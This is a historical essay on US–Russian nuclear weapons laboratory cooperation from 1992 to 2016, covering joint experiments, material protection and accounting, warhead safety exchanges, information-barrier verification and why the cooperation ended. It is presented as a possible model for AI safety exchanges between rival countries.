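# The US–Russian Lab-to-Lab Program as a Model for AI Safety Cooperation Between Rivals

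## How rival weapons laboratories began to work together

For about two decades from 1992, scientists at the three American nuclear weapons laboratories worked directly with the institutes that had designed the Soviet bomb. They started with experiments in basic physics and went on to the protection of nuclear material and warheads. The scientists arranged this work themselves, with authorisation from their governments, and it is usually called lab-to-lab cooperation. It had no real precedent, and it is an obvious example to study now that the United States and China face the question of technical exchanges on AI safety.

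The American laboratories at Los Alamos, New Mexico, and Livermore, California, design nuclear explosives, while Sandia, in Albuquerque, engineers the rest of the weapon, including the parts that keep it safe. Russia also had two design laboratories. VNIIEF, in the city of Sarov (Arzamas-16 in Soviet times), built the first Soviet atomic bomb. VNIITF, in Snezhinsk (Chelyabinsk-70), was its younger competitor in the Urals. Both cities were fenced off and did not appear on Soviet maps. Los Alamos and VNIIEF did most of the early work to establish cooperation, and Livermore and VNIITF took part in the talks from the beginning.

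The fullest record of the cooperation is *Doomed to Cooperate* (2016), a two-volume, 976-page book edited by Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997. The title comes from Lev Ryabev, once the deputy minister in charge of the Russian weapons complex. *Cooperation in a Closed Nuclear City* (Toevs, 2023) quotes him as saying that the two countries had entered the nuclear century "all in one boat" and that their weapons scientists were "doomed to work on these things together". *The Era of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation* (Roth, 2016) counts more than 90 articles and more than 100 American and Russian witnesses in Hecker's book. The first volume covers the origins of the cooperation and the security of weapons and materials. The second covers joint science and efforts to keep weapons scientists employed at home.

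Roth expects *Doomed to Cooperate* to remain the standard reference for years, but complains that its best parts are hard to find among so much raw material. Bunn (2016), in a review with the same title as the book, calls it a true story of scientists saving the world, which he says overstates the case "only slightly". Both reviewers worked at the same Harvard project on nuclear security, and Bunn had helped to shape the early cooperation as a government adviser, so neither is quite an outsider. The book is mostly testimony from participants, few of whom had reason to argue that their work had been wasted. The Russian chapters had also passed a classification review, and the two Russian co-editors withdrew when relations worsened. Los Alamos Science's *Side-by-Side as Equals* (1996) dates from much closer to the events, but it is a conversation among Los Alamos staff, and Hecker ended it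 by saying that he would like to hear the Russian version some day.

### What the Soviet collapse left behind

The Soviet Union left behind thousands of nuclear weapons and a huge stock of weapons-usable plutonium and highly enriched uranium. In *Doomed to Cooperate* (Phippen 2020), an interview for the Los Alamos laboratory's magazine, Hecker put the plutonium alone at close to 150,000 kilograms, when a bomb takes about six. More warheads than ever were coming back for disassembly, which Hecker considers the most dangerous part of a weapon's life, and he was almost certain there would be an accident.

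The stock was dangerous because of the way the Soviets had guarded it. As Bunn points out, they had built their security mainly to keep American spies out. It relied on closed cities, sealed borders and fear of the police, and it worked as long as the state functioned. A chief designer at VNIIEF told the Los Alamos physicist John Shaner that the Americans were lucky, because their open borders and less disciplined military had forced them to design controls into their system. The Soviets had relied on tight borders and discipline, and "now we have neither". The missing controls are called material protection, control and accounting (MPC&A), and they consist of the guards and barriers, access rules and measured records that keep nuclear material from being stolen or lost. The Los Alamos Science participants learned that Russian plants had paper records, but that nobody checked them or could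 draw an inventory from them.

Meanwhile, workers in Russia's closed nuclear cities had stopped receiving regular pay. Stephen Younger, who organised the first joint experiments for Los Alamos, wrote in Los Alamos Science's *Russian-American Collaborations* (1993) that everyone in the cities farmed to survive and that the first signs of malnutrition were showing. Washington worried chiefly about a "brain drain" to Iran or Iraq. According to the Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation Can Reduce Nuclear Risks of Soviet Breakup*, the CIA's director told the Senate in January 1992 that nearly a million people took part in Soviet nuclear weapons production and that one or two thousand of them could design a weapon. Hecker always thought the danger of a brain drain was small because he considered the designers patriots, and the exodus never came. The laboratories themselves believed, according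 to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Experts*, part of an online archive on the program, that the weapons and material would stay safe only if the institutes and their cities stayed stable. Keeping them stable called for long-term work with the institutes rather than job offers to individuals.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

Los Alamos and VNIIEF already knew each other a little through their research. Since the 1960s, each had run a program in pulsed power, which used high explosives to squeeze a magnetic field and produce very large currents and fields for a few millionths of a second. Their scientists followed each other's papers, and in the early 1980s the US Air Force, impressed by a generator that Alexander Pavlovskii of VNIIEF had published, had Los Alamos copy it. Pavlovskii later asked why the Americans had not just ordered one. Max Fowler, his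 counterpart at Los Alamos, had heard of him in 1965 but did not meet him until 1982, and for years Pavlovskii had to give a false home institute.

Official contact came through arms control. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, but the US Senate had not ratified it, largely because the two governments disagreed about how to check each other's yields. About 160 accusations of cheating were on file in Geneva. The Soviets favoured seismic measurement from far away, while the Americans wanted to lower a cable into a second hole next to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the rate at which the cable shortens gives the yield. The two sides settled the dispute through the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which Soviet and American teams measured one explosion in Nevada on 17 August and another at Semipalatinsk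 in Kazakhstan on 14 September, and then compared results.

The numbers agreed well. In the negotiations that followed, engineers from both sides designed devices to stop the sensing cables from picking up anything classified about the bomb. This gave the weapons scientists an example of how to measure something sensitive together without revealing the design behind it. By the time the treaty was ratified in 1990, events had made it irrelevant, as Hecker remarked in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Siegfried Hecker's Interview*.

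The contacts outlasted the treaty's importance. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team and later became Russia's minister of atomic energy, said the main result was "the chance for interpersonal communications with the American nuclear physicists". Evgeny Avrorin, scientific director of VNIITF, thought the experiments were "key to all of our future collaborations" because both sides had built trust by working step by step. Both remarks appear in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. Mikhailov, who had once sat on a committee that chose American cities as targets, told a Los Alamos colleague that the job would be harder now that he could "place faces at those targets". Vadim Simonenko of VNIITF began pressing Hecker in Nevada for joint scientific experiments instead of joint verification ones.

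### The visits of February 1992

The Russians were quicker to reach out. In August 1990 Avrorin brought Shaner and three Livermore scientists into Snezhinsk and gave them thirteen topics for joint work. In October Mikhailov took an American treaty delegation to Sarov, where the 86-year-old Yuli Khariton, the head of the first Soviet bomb project, told them, "I've been waiting forty years for this." The US Department of Energy, which owns the American laboratories, did not respond. Hecker says this was because officials suffer for mistakes and gain nothing from ingenuity, and because they dreaded explaining to Congress why people who could design a bomb were walking around enemy territory. In December 1990 Shaner drafted a plan for the directors to visit each other, agree on topics and procedures, hold technical talks and then start work. Hecker sent it to the National Security Council, which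 was busy with the Gulf War, and heard nothing for about nine months.

This changed only when the Soviet Union collapsed. On 16 December 1991 the energy secretary, James Watkins, asked his laboratory directors how to keep Soviet weapons scientists at home. Hecker suggested asking the Russian directors, and Watkins told him to do it. In Russia, Mikhailov went straight to President Yeltsin, who agreed at once. The directors of VNIIEF and VNIITF, Vladimir Belugin and Vladimir Nechai, visited Livermore on 9–11 February 1992 and Los Alamos on 12 February, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*. Hecker and Livermore's director, John Nuckolls, flew to Sarov and Snezhinsk later that month.

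The first half of the exchange was stiff and somewhat suspicious. The second half changed minds, especially Hecker's. The Russians showed him three-dimensional calculations of implosions that he called exquisite, done on computers a thousand times worse than his own. They said that having poor machines had forced them to think harder. Hecker concludes in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Science Collaboration* that the Russians knew as much about nuclear weapons as the Americans did, so he had national security secrets to guard but no general scientific lead to protect. This made matters much simpler, because two sides of equal skill can show each other a good deal before either has anything to lose.

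The Russians made clear that they wanted partners. Pavlovskii said forcefully that his institute was not interested in welfare. Working with Los Alamos would also give the institutes badly needed standing with their own government. Their willingness to cooperate had limits, however. When Hecker asked how they would account for their plutonium in an emergency, they responded with stony silence.

In Snezhinsk, the four laboratories drew up a list of proposals covering basic physics, the control of nuclear material, warhead safety and arms control, with many caveats that nothing was binding until Washington agreed. Watkins approved the scientific proposals almost immediately, but said the rest had to go through the interagency process that governed American aid to the former Soviet Union.

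### How a lab-to-lab contract worked

That aid was the Nunn–Lugar program, also called Cooperative Threat Reduction, which Congress had created in November 1991 with $400 million of Defense Department money to secure and dismantle former Soviet weapons. Governments negotiated each agreement separately. In the program's early years the money could not go to Russians, so American firms supplied the goods and American staff did the work. The program was also slow: the following July, GAO's *Russian Nuclear Weapons* (1992) reported to Congress that most of the money was not yet tied to specific projects.

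Los Alamos worked on a much smaller scale. In May 1992 officials from the Energy and State departments set the ground rules. The main one was that the laboratories must brief Washington on everything. In June Younger, Fowler and two colleagues went to Sarov. Belugin opened the meeting by complaining that Americans "talk, talk, talk but never do anything" and walked out. By the end of the week the two sides had picked six topics in pulsed power and promised to run experiments on two of them. They signed contracts that autumn.

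The Energy Department backed the idea but gave no money, and it did not want funds from the American weapons program going to Russia. Hecker therefore paid from Los Alamos's discretionary research budget. Younger and Shaner made this defensible in Washington with a rule that the Russians would receive money only on delivery. For $100,000, VNIIEF would test its largest generator at Sarov with American instruments attached. For another $100,000, it would supply five of Pavlovskii's high-field generators for experiments at Los Alamos. Los Alamos did not ask how the institute spent the money, but because it paid nothing in advance, nobody could accuse it of financing something improper. The prices were also low, given that copying a single Pavlovskii generator in the 1980s had cost the Americans nearly $300,000.

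Payment on delivery was hard on the Russians, who had to do the work before they were paid for it, while their salaries were not arriving. In August 1993, with the first experiment already late, Belugin told Younger in private that his institute had heard many American promises and seen no money, and that without help it would "have to do something else". Senator Pete Domenici of New Mexico repeated this on the Senate floor and warned that America was driving the Russians into the hands of the Chinese.

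The first joint shot followed in September. The generator, a ten-foot column, stood between a Russian and an American flag at the Sarov firing point, and it worked. Lindemuth (2017), a Los Alamos participant, recalls in the memoir *Lab-to-Lab* that Khariton told the visitors that after so many bad years "this work is extraordinary". A month later eight Russians were inside the fence at Los Alamos, helping to measure the magnetic field at which a high-temperature superconductor stops superconducting, and each side now knew that the other would do what it had agreed to do.

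In January 1994 the two directors signed an umbrella contract with a ceiling of $2 million. It settled the legal terms once, so that each new project needed only a two-page task order, which became the standard form. *20 Years of US/Russian Laboratory Cooperation in Science and Technology 1992-2012* (Reinovsky, Schilling and colleagues, 2013) lists its parts as a statement of work, a schedule, a list of deliverables and a joint publication at the end, on unclassified topics only. If a project came too close to either country's secrets, the partners dropped it without recording who had objected. Sandia and Livermore each built up a smaller portfolio than Los Alamos. Sandia also worked with VNIIA, its nearest Russian equivalent, in Moscow.

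Hecker did not see any of this as a substitute for Nunn–Lugar. That law gave the laboratories political cover, and he said that without it their critics would have accused them of making policy. Nunn–Lugar also did things that no laboratory contract could, such as destroying missile silos and helping to bring warheads back to Russia from Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Joseph Pilat, another Los Alamos participant, added that the Russian bureaucracy was at least as much to blame as the American one for the early deadlock.

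### Did science have to come first?

Hecker argues that shared science made the security work possible. Scientists like to discover and build things, and doing so together earned them each other's professional respect. That respect made it easier to trust each other, and trust let them raise subjects that diplomats could not. The best evidence is from 1994. Government talks on nuclear material had dragged on for two years, but when Younger telephoned Radi Ilkaev of VNIIEF to propose a laboratory program instead, Moscow approved it in a weekend.

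The scientists did not choose this order, however. Their February 1992 list already included material control and warhead safety, but Watkins held those back. Some safety work also went ahead without joint physics research coming first. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapons* dates the first direct engagement on warhead safety and security to 1991–92, under Nunn–Lugar, with laboratory experts settling the technical details. In a 2023 round table from the same center, Ilkaev attributes the early trips to America largely to an interest in safety. He says that after the Chernobyl reactor accident, Russian weapons specialists wanted technical safeguards against human error. The Americans were ahead in these, so a Russian delegation went to Sandia to look at them.

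The specialists who planned the 1994 program had also met through the government channel. Ilkaev and two VNIIEF colleagues had been discussing a storage site for dismantled warheads with their Los Alamos counterparts since August 1992, a year before the first joint shot. They had the designs and knew each other, but the Americans had no way to pay the Russians for their work. By 1994 the physics program had produced a contract that allowed such payments, and VNIIEF had come to trust one of the Americans involved. The new program still needed outside funding. That spring Congress had criticized the Energy Department over reported thefts of nuclear material, and the department's new under secretary, Charles Curtis, was looking for something to fund.

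## How the laboratories secured nuclear material and protected their secrets

Two days after a Senate hearing on reported thefts of nuclear material, Curtis asked Hecker whether anything could be done to help the Russians guard theirs. Augustson and Phillips (1996) recall in *Russian-American MPC&A* that Hecker was ready with a proposal to add MPC&A to Los Alamos's existing work with VNIIEF. Curtis found $2 million in his department's 1994 budget. Augustson, a safeguards specialist at Los Alamos, and two colleagues drew up a plan that split the money about equally among Russian salaries, American salaries and equipment.

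### What each part of MPC&A can catch

Physical protection means fences, guards, strong doors and sensors. It stops outsiders, or slows them down until the guards arrive, and Russia already had a good deal of it. Forty miles of double fence surrounded Sarov, with armed patrols. But a fence does little to prevent theft by an employee who is allowed inside. The Institute of Physics and Power Engineering in Obninsk, a civilian reactor center, kept about eight tonnes of plutonium and highly enriched uranium as disks the size of hockey pucks. Their metal cladding blocked enough radiation that a thief could safely carry out a few in his pockets.

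Material control is meant to prevent theft by insiders. It restricts who may handle nuclear material and forbids anyone to handle it alone, and it uses badges, seals and radiation detectors at the doors. Its weak point is that staff can defeat the rule against working alone by agreeing to steal together. A broken seal also shows only that somebody has opened a container, not how much material is gone.

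Only material accounting can reveal a theft nobody noticed. The plant calculates how much material it should have and compares that with what it measures. In an invented example, a plant starts the month with 100.0 kg of plutonium, receives 20.0 kg and ships 15.0 kg, so its books show 105.0 kg, but the staff measure 104.7 kg. The 0.3 kg shortfall could be due to theft or measurement error. If the measurement error for the whole balance has a standard deviation of 0.2 kg, the shortfall is 1.5 standard deviations, and error alone would produce one at least that large about one time in fifteen. An alarm set at three standard deviations, or 0.6 kg, would not go off.

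The plant could set the alarm lower, but at one standard deviation it would go off falsely about once every six months, and people would soon stop taking it seriously. At three standard deviations, someone who steals 0.3 kg has roughly a 7 percent chance of setting it off. If he did this every month, he would have 8 kg in a little over two years. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2000) gives 8 kg of plutonium as enough for a bomb, slightly more than Hecker's figure of six. Adding up the balances over many months would probably expose him, but by then the material would have left the plant. The problem is worse at large plants. With forty times the stock and the same relative precision, the standard deviation would itself be 8 kg.

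Accounting alone therefore cannot stop small thefts, and it has to be paired with controls that work on the day of the theft. Accounting works much better for sealed items, because staff can count them, so Obninsk began putting bar codes on its tens of thousands of disks. Augustson and Phillips expected the job to take three years.

### Six contracts and a model vault

In June 1994 a small group from Los Alamos went to Sarov and signed six contracts in two days. Five were for separate pieces of a computerised control and accounting system. Under the sixth, VNIIEF would combine the pieces into a demonstration that could interest the heads of other Russian institutes. The Americans contributed money, advice and equipment, but the Russians designed and built the entire demonstration, and about half of its 39 systems were Russian. It was running by January 1995.

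The demonstration imitated a storage site. Everyone came in through one entrance, where machines checked their palm, badge and personal number. Managers then went to an office with two central computers and had no further direct contact with the material handlers. To get the key to a room, two handlers and a security officer had to identify themselves together. When a container arrived, they compared its bar code with the paperwork, weighed it, inspected the seal and took its "radiation passport", a rough measurement of its gamma rays and neutrons, which is different for every container. When they moved it to another room, a timer started, and an alarm sounded if the container did not arrive in time. In the vault, each container stood on a tray that sensed its weight. A thief would have had to get past several independent checks at once, and the plant could have discovered the theft before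 the next inventory.

The work at the Kurchatov Institute, a reactor research center in Moscow, was cruder, but it protected real material. Building 116 held two experimental reactors whose fuel was in tiny pellets and baseball-sized pebbles, each containing a few grams of nuclear material. Workers cleared the trees and bushes around the building, put up a proper fence, and sealed the windows and every entrance but one. There they installed a "people trap", which weighed and identified each person, checked for metal and radiation, and trapped anyone who failed. The institute also took a full inventory. In December 1994 it became the first institute in Russia to demonstrate its new safeguards.

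*Nuclear Materials*, a page in the same online archive as *Lab-to-Lab*, attributes much of the program's later growth to these two projects. Mikhailov liked the VNIIEF model so much that in May 1995 he had it moved to a conference room next to his office in Moscow. Well over a hundred officials from the two countries went through it in one day. Russian naval officers visited Building 116 in February 1996 and then signed their own contracts through Kurchatov, which had designed their submarine reactors. Funding for the laboratory program rose from $2 million in 1994 to $15 million in 1995 and a planned $45 million in 1996.

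Demonstration probably worked so well because it avoided the problem of secrecy. A model vault has no secrets in it, so anybody could walk around it and ask questions. Russian weapons scientists presented it, and a visiting plant manager could talk to them about his own building with no American in the room. He could learn how to guard his material without revealing what he had. The Navy also had a more pressing motive. In 1993 two sailors had stolen 4.5 kg of highly enriched uranium from a shipyard in Murmansk, and Energy Department officials told GAO that incidents like this had made the Navy take theft seriously.

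### How much was secured

In March 2000, GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress, estimated that about 650 tonnes of material were at risk in Russia and the other former Soviet states. The Energy Department had completed security systems in buildings that held about 50 tonnes, or 7 percent. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2001) reported improved security for 192 of the 603 tonnes in Russia alone. By the end of fiscal 2006, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007), the department had spent about $1.3 billion on material sites in Russia and other countries, and the department described 175 buildings with about 300 tonnes as "secured".

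Most of the apparent increase between 2000 and 2001 came from a change in definition. Of the 192 tonnes, 106 had received only "rapid upgrades", such as bricked-up windows, stronger doors and the two-person rule. By the previous year's standard, the figure would have been 86 tonnes. The 2007 total has the same problem, since 51 of the 175 "secured" buildings still lacked their full systems. In 2006 the department had also switched from measuring progress in tonnes to counting buildings. That was a poor choice, because a building may hold a few kilograms or many tonnes. In 2000 more than half of the finished buildings were at Russian civilian sites, which held only about 5 percent of the material.

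Simple measures can greatly improve security. At Mayak, a plutonium producer in the Urals, the program laid one-ton interlocking concrete blocks over trenches holding more than 5,000 containers of plutonium. Accounting for nuclear material was much harder to improve. A 1999 National Research Council report, quoted in *The Lessons of U.S.-Russian Materials Security Cooperation*, found considerable progress in physical protection but little in the "primitive material accountancy systems" at almost all sites.

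Access was a bigger obstacle than money. More than 90 percent of the material was in the Russian weapons complex, and by 2000 the program had finished work on only 11 of the 171 buildings there. Russian law treats the design and security of those buildings as a state secret. At Sarov, where VNIIEF had built the model vault, the American team could not tell which buildings had received the systems it was paying for, and in September 1999 the Energy Department suspended new work there and in Snezhinsk. At a fuel plant in Elektrostal, the department had tried to earn access by first equipping a building that held no weapons-usable material. The plant then kept the Americans out of the buildings that held such material, and the department stopped work there too. In 2007 two warhead plants with hundreds of tonnes of material were still closed to the program, and Rosatom, the successor to Mikhailov's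 ministry, said it was not interested in cooperating on them. The Russian Navy was much more open. The department had limited its own team on the naval projects to four people, and its program manager believed that this helped overcome Russian worries about revealing where the fuel was.

GAO also doubted that the equipment would keep working. In 2001 its auditors found the gate to a building with nuclear material open and unattended. A panel of laboratory experts had judged that the new systems were reducing the risk of theft at 22 of the 30 sites it reviewed, but the panel relied on documents and generally did not visit the sites. The department had no way to check on systems in the years after installation. By 2007 Congress had set January 2013 as the date for Russia to take over all the funding, but the department still could not track whether the sites were on course for that. Rosatom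 refused the auditors access to its sites for the 2007 review, so they visited only four sites outside its control.

### Talking about warheads without describing them

Plutonium is much the same in both countries, so scientists can discuss how to guard it without giving away many secrets. Warheads are harder to discuss because almost any detail of their design is secret. Even so, the Russians asked to talk about them quite early. At Los Alamos in December 1992, Ilkaev proposed unclassified discussions on dismantling warheads safely.

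*A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (Hecker, 2023) gathers the memories of 22 participants. While the governments deliberated, Sandia started workshops and small contracts with its own money, and by September 1993 it had 40 projects under way for a total of $500,000. The formal agreement, WSSX, came in December 1994 and took effect the following June. Each American laboratory led one working group with a Russian partner: Los Alamos and VNIIEF on dismantlement, Sandia and VNIIA on storage and transport, and Livermore and VNIITF on emergency response and the handling of sensitive information.

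The participants protected their secrets partly by choosing topics around the warhead instead of inside it, such as containers, fire, lightning and the reliability of staff. Olga Vorontsova of VNIIEF recalls that they sorted information into three kinds: what they could never exchange, what American and Russian specialists could tell only each other, and what they could tell anyone. Within those limits, they relied a good deal on "negative guidance", which meant telling an expert what to leave out and trusting his judgment on the rest. When Arkady Brish, a veteran weapons designer at VNIIA, went to lecture at Sandia, Mikhailov told him that he could explain the general approach but not go into details. Negative guidance requires experts who know exactly what is secret, because even an objection can reveal something. Avrorin says that before the Joint Verification Experiment, it was hard at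 first to tell the Americans what their cables might pick up without disclosing the secret. The two sides solved this by filtering out the high-frequency part of the signal, which the measurement did not need.

Some of the exchanges were immediately useful. At a workshop on dismantlement in Sarov in 2000, Livermore specialists described using a common industrial solvent, dimethyl sulfoxide, to dissolve high explosive stuck to other warhead parts. The Russians had the same problem, and one of them said the Americans had given them a gift. The advice was about the chemistry of glue and explosive, so nobody had to say what the parts looked like. Hecker and Paul White, who handled these contacts for Los Alamos, count more than 100 joint projects. They give that figure in *U.S.-Russian teamwork kept nuclear weapons safe*, an article on the website of CISAC, Hecker's research center at Stanford,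 and cite a Russian safety expert who credits the exchanges with new federal rules on weapons safety and emergency response.

Russian weapons institutes and companies built a system called AMIS to monitor the condition of stored warheads inside their closed containers. Sandia had developed a similar system, and the two sides swapped systems and tested each other's. The TOBOS project then took AMIS to a Defense Ministry research center near St Petersburg and tested versions for storage, trucks and trains. Andrey Sviridov of VNIIA thinks TOBOS may have been the only WSSX project in which the two militaries actively took part, and says Russian military sites later used some of the technology. The Russian military probably would not have accepted an American sensor next to its warheads. Because the system was Russian, the Americans could help test it without needing to see a warhead.

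The US government also limited what it would share. Mikhailov left a meeting with the US energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, believing that Russia would get fast modern computers, but the State and Commerce departments prohibited the transfer, which caused friction for years. The method also worked less well as the topics came closer to the weapon itself. Rodion Voznyuk of VNIITF recalls that the authorities turned down joint computer modelling of dismantlement. He says it is difficult to discuss such a subject in general terms because "you have to get specific".

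### The information barrier

When a country promises to dismantle a warhead, the other side needs a way to confirm that the sealed container in front of it holds a real weapon part. A good radiation measurement would confirm this, but it would also reveal the amount and composition of the plutonium. Bukharin explains in *Russian and US technology development* that technical solutions became more important in the late 1990s, once it was clear that neither state would exchange classified data. The main idea was the information barrier, which puts a sealed computer between the detectors and the inspector. The computer compares the measurement with agreed thresholds and shows only a yes or no for each.

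On 16 August 2000, Los Alamos demonstrated a machine for checking plutonium to a Russian delegation, using the plutonium core of an actual nuclear weapon, known as a pit. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)* describes the six attributes the machine tested. It checked whether plutonium was present, whether there was more than 500 grams of it, and whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1, as it is in weapon-grade material. It also checked whether the plutonium dated from before 1997, whether it was free of oxide, and whether it was symmetrical, meaning that none of eight banks of detectors differed by more than 15 percent from the average. The thresholds themselves revealed no secrets. The United States had already made public that every plutonium pit in its arsenal contains at least 500 grams, so the Russians learned nothing new from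 a "yes" on mass.

The demonstration was meant to address both the hosts' worry that the machine would leak secrets and the visitors' worry that somebody had rigged it to give a positive result every time. The Americans first ran the machine in an open mode on two unclassified samples, a lopsided stack of plutonium plates and 1.5 kg of plutonium oxide. They switched to secure mode for the pit. Then they let the Russians choose one of the samples for a second measurement in secure mode, to show that the results stayed the same. They also showed that the machine shut itself down when somebody tried to get past the barrier, and invited the visitors to inspect the equipment.

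The pit passed without any release of classified data. A symmetrical lump of weapon-grade plutonium of the right age would also have passed, so the result did not prove that the object was a weapon part. One visit also could not prove that the machine had not been rigged. Real inspectors would have needed to examine the hardware and software at length, and the demonstration was only meant to persuade the Russians that this was possible.

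The Russians were also working on the problem. *Information Barrier Technology For Warhead Dismantlement Transparency* (Voznyuk, Charles and colleagues) describes a method that VNIITF developed under a contract with Sandia. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) has co-authors from Los Alamos, Livermore, VNIIEF, Obninsk and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Augustson and Phillips had pictured one of them, Sergei Razinkov of VNIIEF, five years earlier, examining an American gamma-ray detector for the model vault. Experience in guarding plutonium evidently carried over into verifying it. But no treaty has used an information barrier. White says the two governments never put this work to practical use and that it remains "on the shelf".

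Hecker and White maintain that the exchanges compromised neither side's nuclear secrets. Their word is not conclusive, because a government that had lost a secret would be unlikely to disclose it. But after watching WSSX closely for five years, both governments renewed it in 2000 and extended it to cover dismantlement. They would probably not have done so if their security services had found a serious leak. The agreement lapsed in 2005.

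### Did the program prevent a disaster?

In the epilogue to his book, Hecker writes that "none of the West's fears about the Russian nuclear complex came to pass". He says there was no serious nuclear accident, nobody stole or sold a weapon, and there was "only minimal loss of nuclear material".

As far as anyone knows, the claim of "minimal loss" is right, but it can cover only known losses. The thefts in the GAO reports are small. Besides the uranium from Murmansk, which the authorities recovered, there were incidents at the Luch plant in Podolsk, and in January 2007 the press reported that Georgia had seized about 100 grams of highly enriched uranium from a Russian who was trying to sell it. Other thefts may have gone unnoticed, because most Russian plants had no reliable inventory when the Soviet Union fell. If someone stole material in 1992 and the plant did its first proper count in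 1996, the count would not reveal the theft.

It is harder to say how much the program contributed to this record. The worst years were the early 1990s, before the first contracts in mid-1994. By early 2000, buildings with finished systems held 7 percent of the material, so the other 93 percent had gone the whole decade without one. Hecker's good record also covers the warhead plants that never let the program in. Something else must have protected most of the stock most of the time. The old fences and guards surely helped, as did the loyalty of people who kept guarding plutonium after their pay stopped. Thieves may also have had trouble finding buyers. *Nuclear Materials*, though it comes from an archive that celebrates the program, gives much of the credit for later improvements to Russian specialists and state money.

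This does not mean that the program was unnecessary. When a danger is rare, a clean record is weak evidence either way. Suppose that the risk of a catastrophic theft was 2 percent a year and that the program cut it to 1 percent. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Over twenty years, the chance of no such theft would be about 67 percent without the program and 82 percent with it. A clean record would be the more likely result in both cases, even though the program would have nearly halved the chance of a catastrophe.

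The case for the program is therefore stronger at particular sites than for Russia as a whole. Obninsk held tonnes of plutonium and uranium in pieces small enough to fit in a pocket, and after the program it had detectors at the door that could pick up a single disk of the material. Security improved similarly at Kurchatov and in the Navy, and some 10,000 specialists were trained. The evidence on warhead safety is mostly testimony, but some of it comes from Russians who did not need American approval. Brish, one of Russia's most honoured weapons designers, told Hecker that without the discussions with the Americans, warhead safety "would have been unjustifiably ignored".

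## Why the cooperation ended

The cooperation ended one agreement at a time over more than a decade, starting with the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange (WSSX). In Hecker's round table, Rodion Voznyuk of VNIITF recalls that politicians told his institute in 2003 not to sign any new contracts under WSSX. Russia chose not to extend the agreement in 2005, according to a memo by Alla Kassianova, who worked on Hecker's book, for the scholars' network PONARS Eurasia. Sandia had no new projects by 2006 and finished the old ones by 2009. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding dates the end of the exchange to 2007, which falls in the middle of this wind-down.

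The original Nunn–Lugar agreement, which gave legal protection to Americans working in Russia, lasted longer. In June 2006 the two governments extended it by seven years, as AFP's *US And Russian Nuclear Weapons Deal Extended* (2006) reported, but in June 2013 Russia declined to renew it. The work on nuclear material continued because the governments moved it under a 2003 multilateral agreement on nuclear environmental projects. In September 2013 they also signed a new agreement on scientific research, which covered civil nuclear energy, nonproliferation, fusion and medical uses of radiation, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Suspends Another Nuclear Agreement With the U.S* (2016). Kassianova thought it could also have given the weapons laboratories a legal basis for working together again.

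Because of the crisis in Ukraine, both governments refused from February 2014 to authorise meetings between their weapons scientists and kept them from attending each other's conferences. In December, Russia responded to American sanctions by ending nearly all the remaining joint work on nuclear material, three years earlier than the Americans had planned. A ceremony outside Sarov marked the end of the work.

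On 3 October 2016 President Putin suspended an agreement to dispose of 68 tonnes of surplus weapons-grade plutonium, citing "unfriendly actions" by the United States (Reif, *Russia Suspends Plutonium Agreement*, 2016). Two days later his government suspended the 2013 research agreement and cancelled another on converting Russian research reactors to low-enriched uranium, which is unsuitable for bombs. Little cooperation remained by then. The reactor agreement had been on hold since 2014, and the US Energy Department said that losing it would have "no practical impact" (Physics World, *US unfazed by Russia ending reactor co-operation*, 2016).

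### Russia no longer needed the money

In the early 1990s, even a small American contract was a great help to a Russian institute. Yuri Barmakov, who directed VNIIA, says his institute at first took part out of curiosity and for the money. As its finances improved, it became more interested in scientific problems, but by then, in the early 2000s, its work with the American laboratories was already slowing.

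The Russians were also uncomfortable depending on American money. The WSSX agreement called for Russia to contribute funds from the beginning, but Olga Vorontsova of VNIIEF says that it could not afford to in the 1990s. She compares the inequality to a sword of Damocles hanging over the relationship. Ryabev had warned an American official that there would be suspicion if only one side benefited.

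In December 2010 GAO called high-level Russian commitment to nuclear security cooperation "questionable". The Russian government was reluctant to tell the Americans how much of its own money it planned to spend on security, because it considered the figures very sensitive. GAO also judged that Russia was unlikely to take over the new systems by the 2013 deadline, and Congress moved the deadline to January 2018.

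Russia's recovery explains quite well why it dropped the Nunn–Lugar agreement, which treated it as a recipient of aid. It explains less well why the cooperation ended in December 2014. In October 2012, long after the worst years, Rosatom had signed a plan that listed the remaining work on nuclear material, building by building, through 2017. Russia was apparently willing to accept American help for several more years, so something else must have ended it early.

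### Lawyers, officials and security services

Many participants blame the two bureaucracies. Jerry Freedman, who handled the scientific exchanges for the Energy Department, says that by late 2002 both the money and the list of permitted topics were shrinking. Officials on both sides had become slower to approve contracts because they worried about liability, and the Russians wanted a more formal agreement between the governments. In 2006, after WSSX had expired, the Americans proposed two additional documents, one on liability and one on intellectual property. Vorontsova says the legal discussions took a lot of time and effort, and meanwhile there was no basis for signing new contracts. In 2008 Sergei Kiriyenko, the head of Rosatom, suggested a separate agreement on basic and applied research, which the governments signed five years later.

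The two countries also disagreed over the work on nuclear material, above all over access to buildings. The Energy Department ran a project called "certification and taxation" to speed up Russian approval of security equipment.

WSSX had meanwhile moved away from its purpose. Around 2000, the Energy Department greatly increased the program's funding, brought in laboratories that did not work on weapons, and added arms control and the monitoring of dismantlement. Robert Huelskamp of Sandia says the program lost its focus on safety and security, as well as the exchange that the "X" in its name stood for. Roger Hagengruber, the Sandia vice president who had funded the first workshops, thinks the work went very well until the government became involved "in a rather naive way, wasting money and tainting the relationships". Companies and former officials then tried to profit from the work, and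 he believes this "nuclear tourism" helped turn the Russian Federal Security Service against the cooperation.

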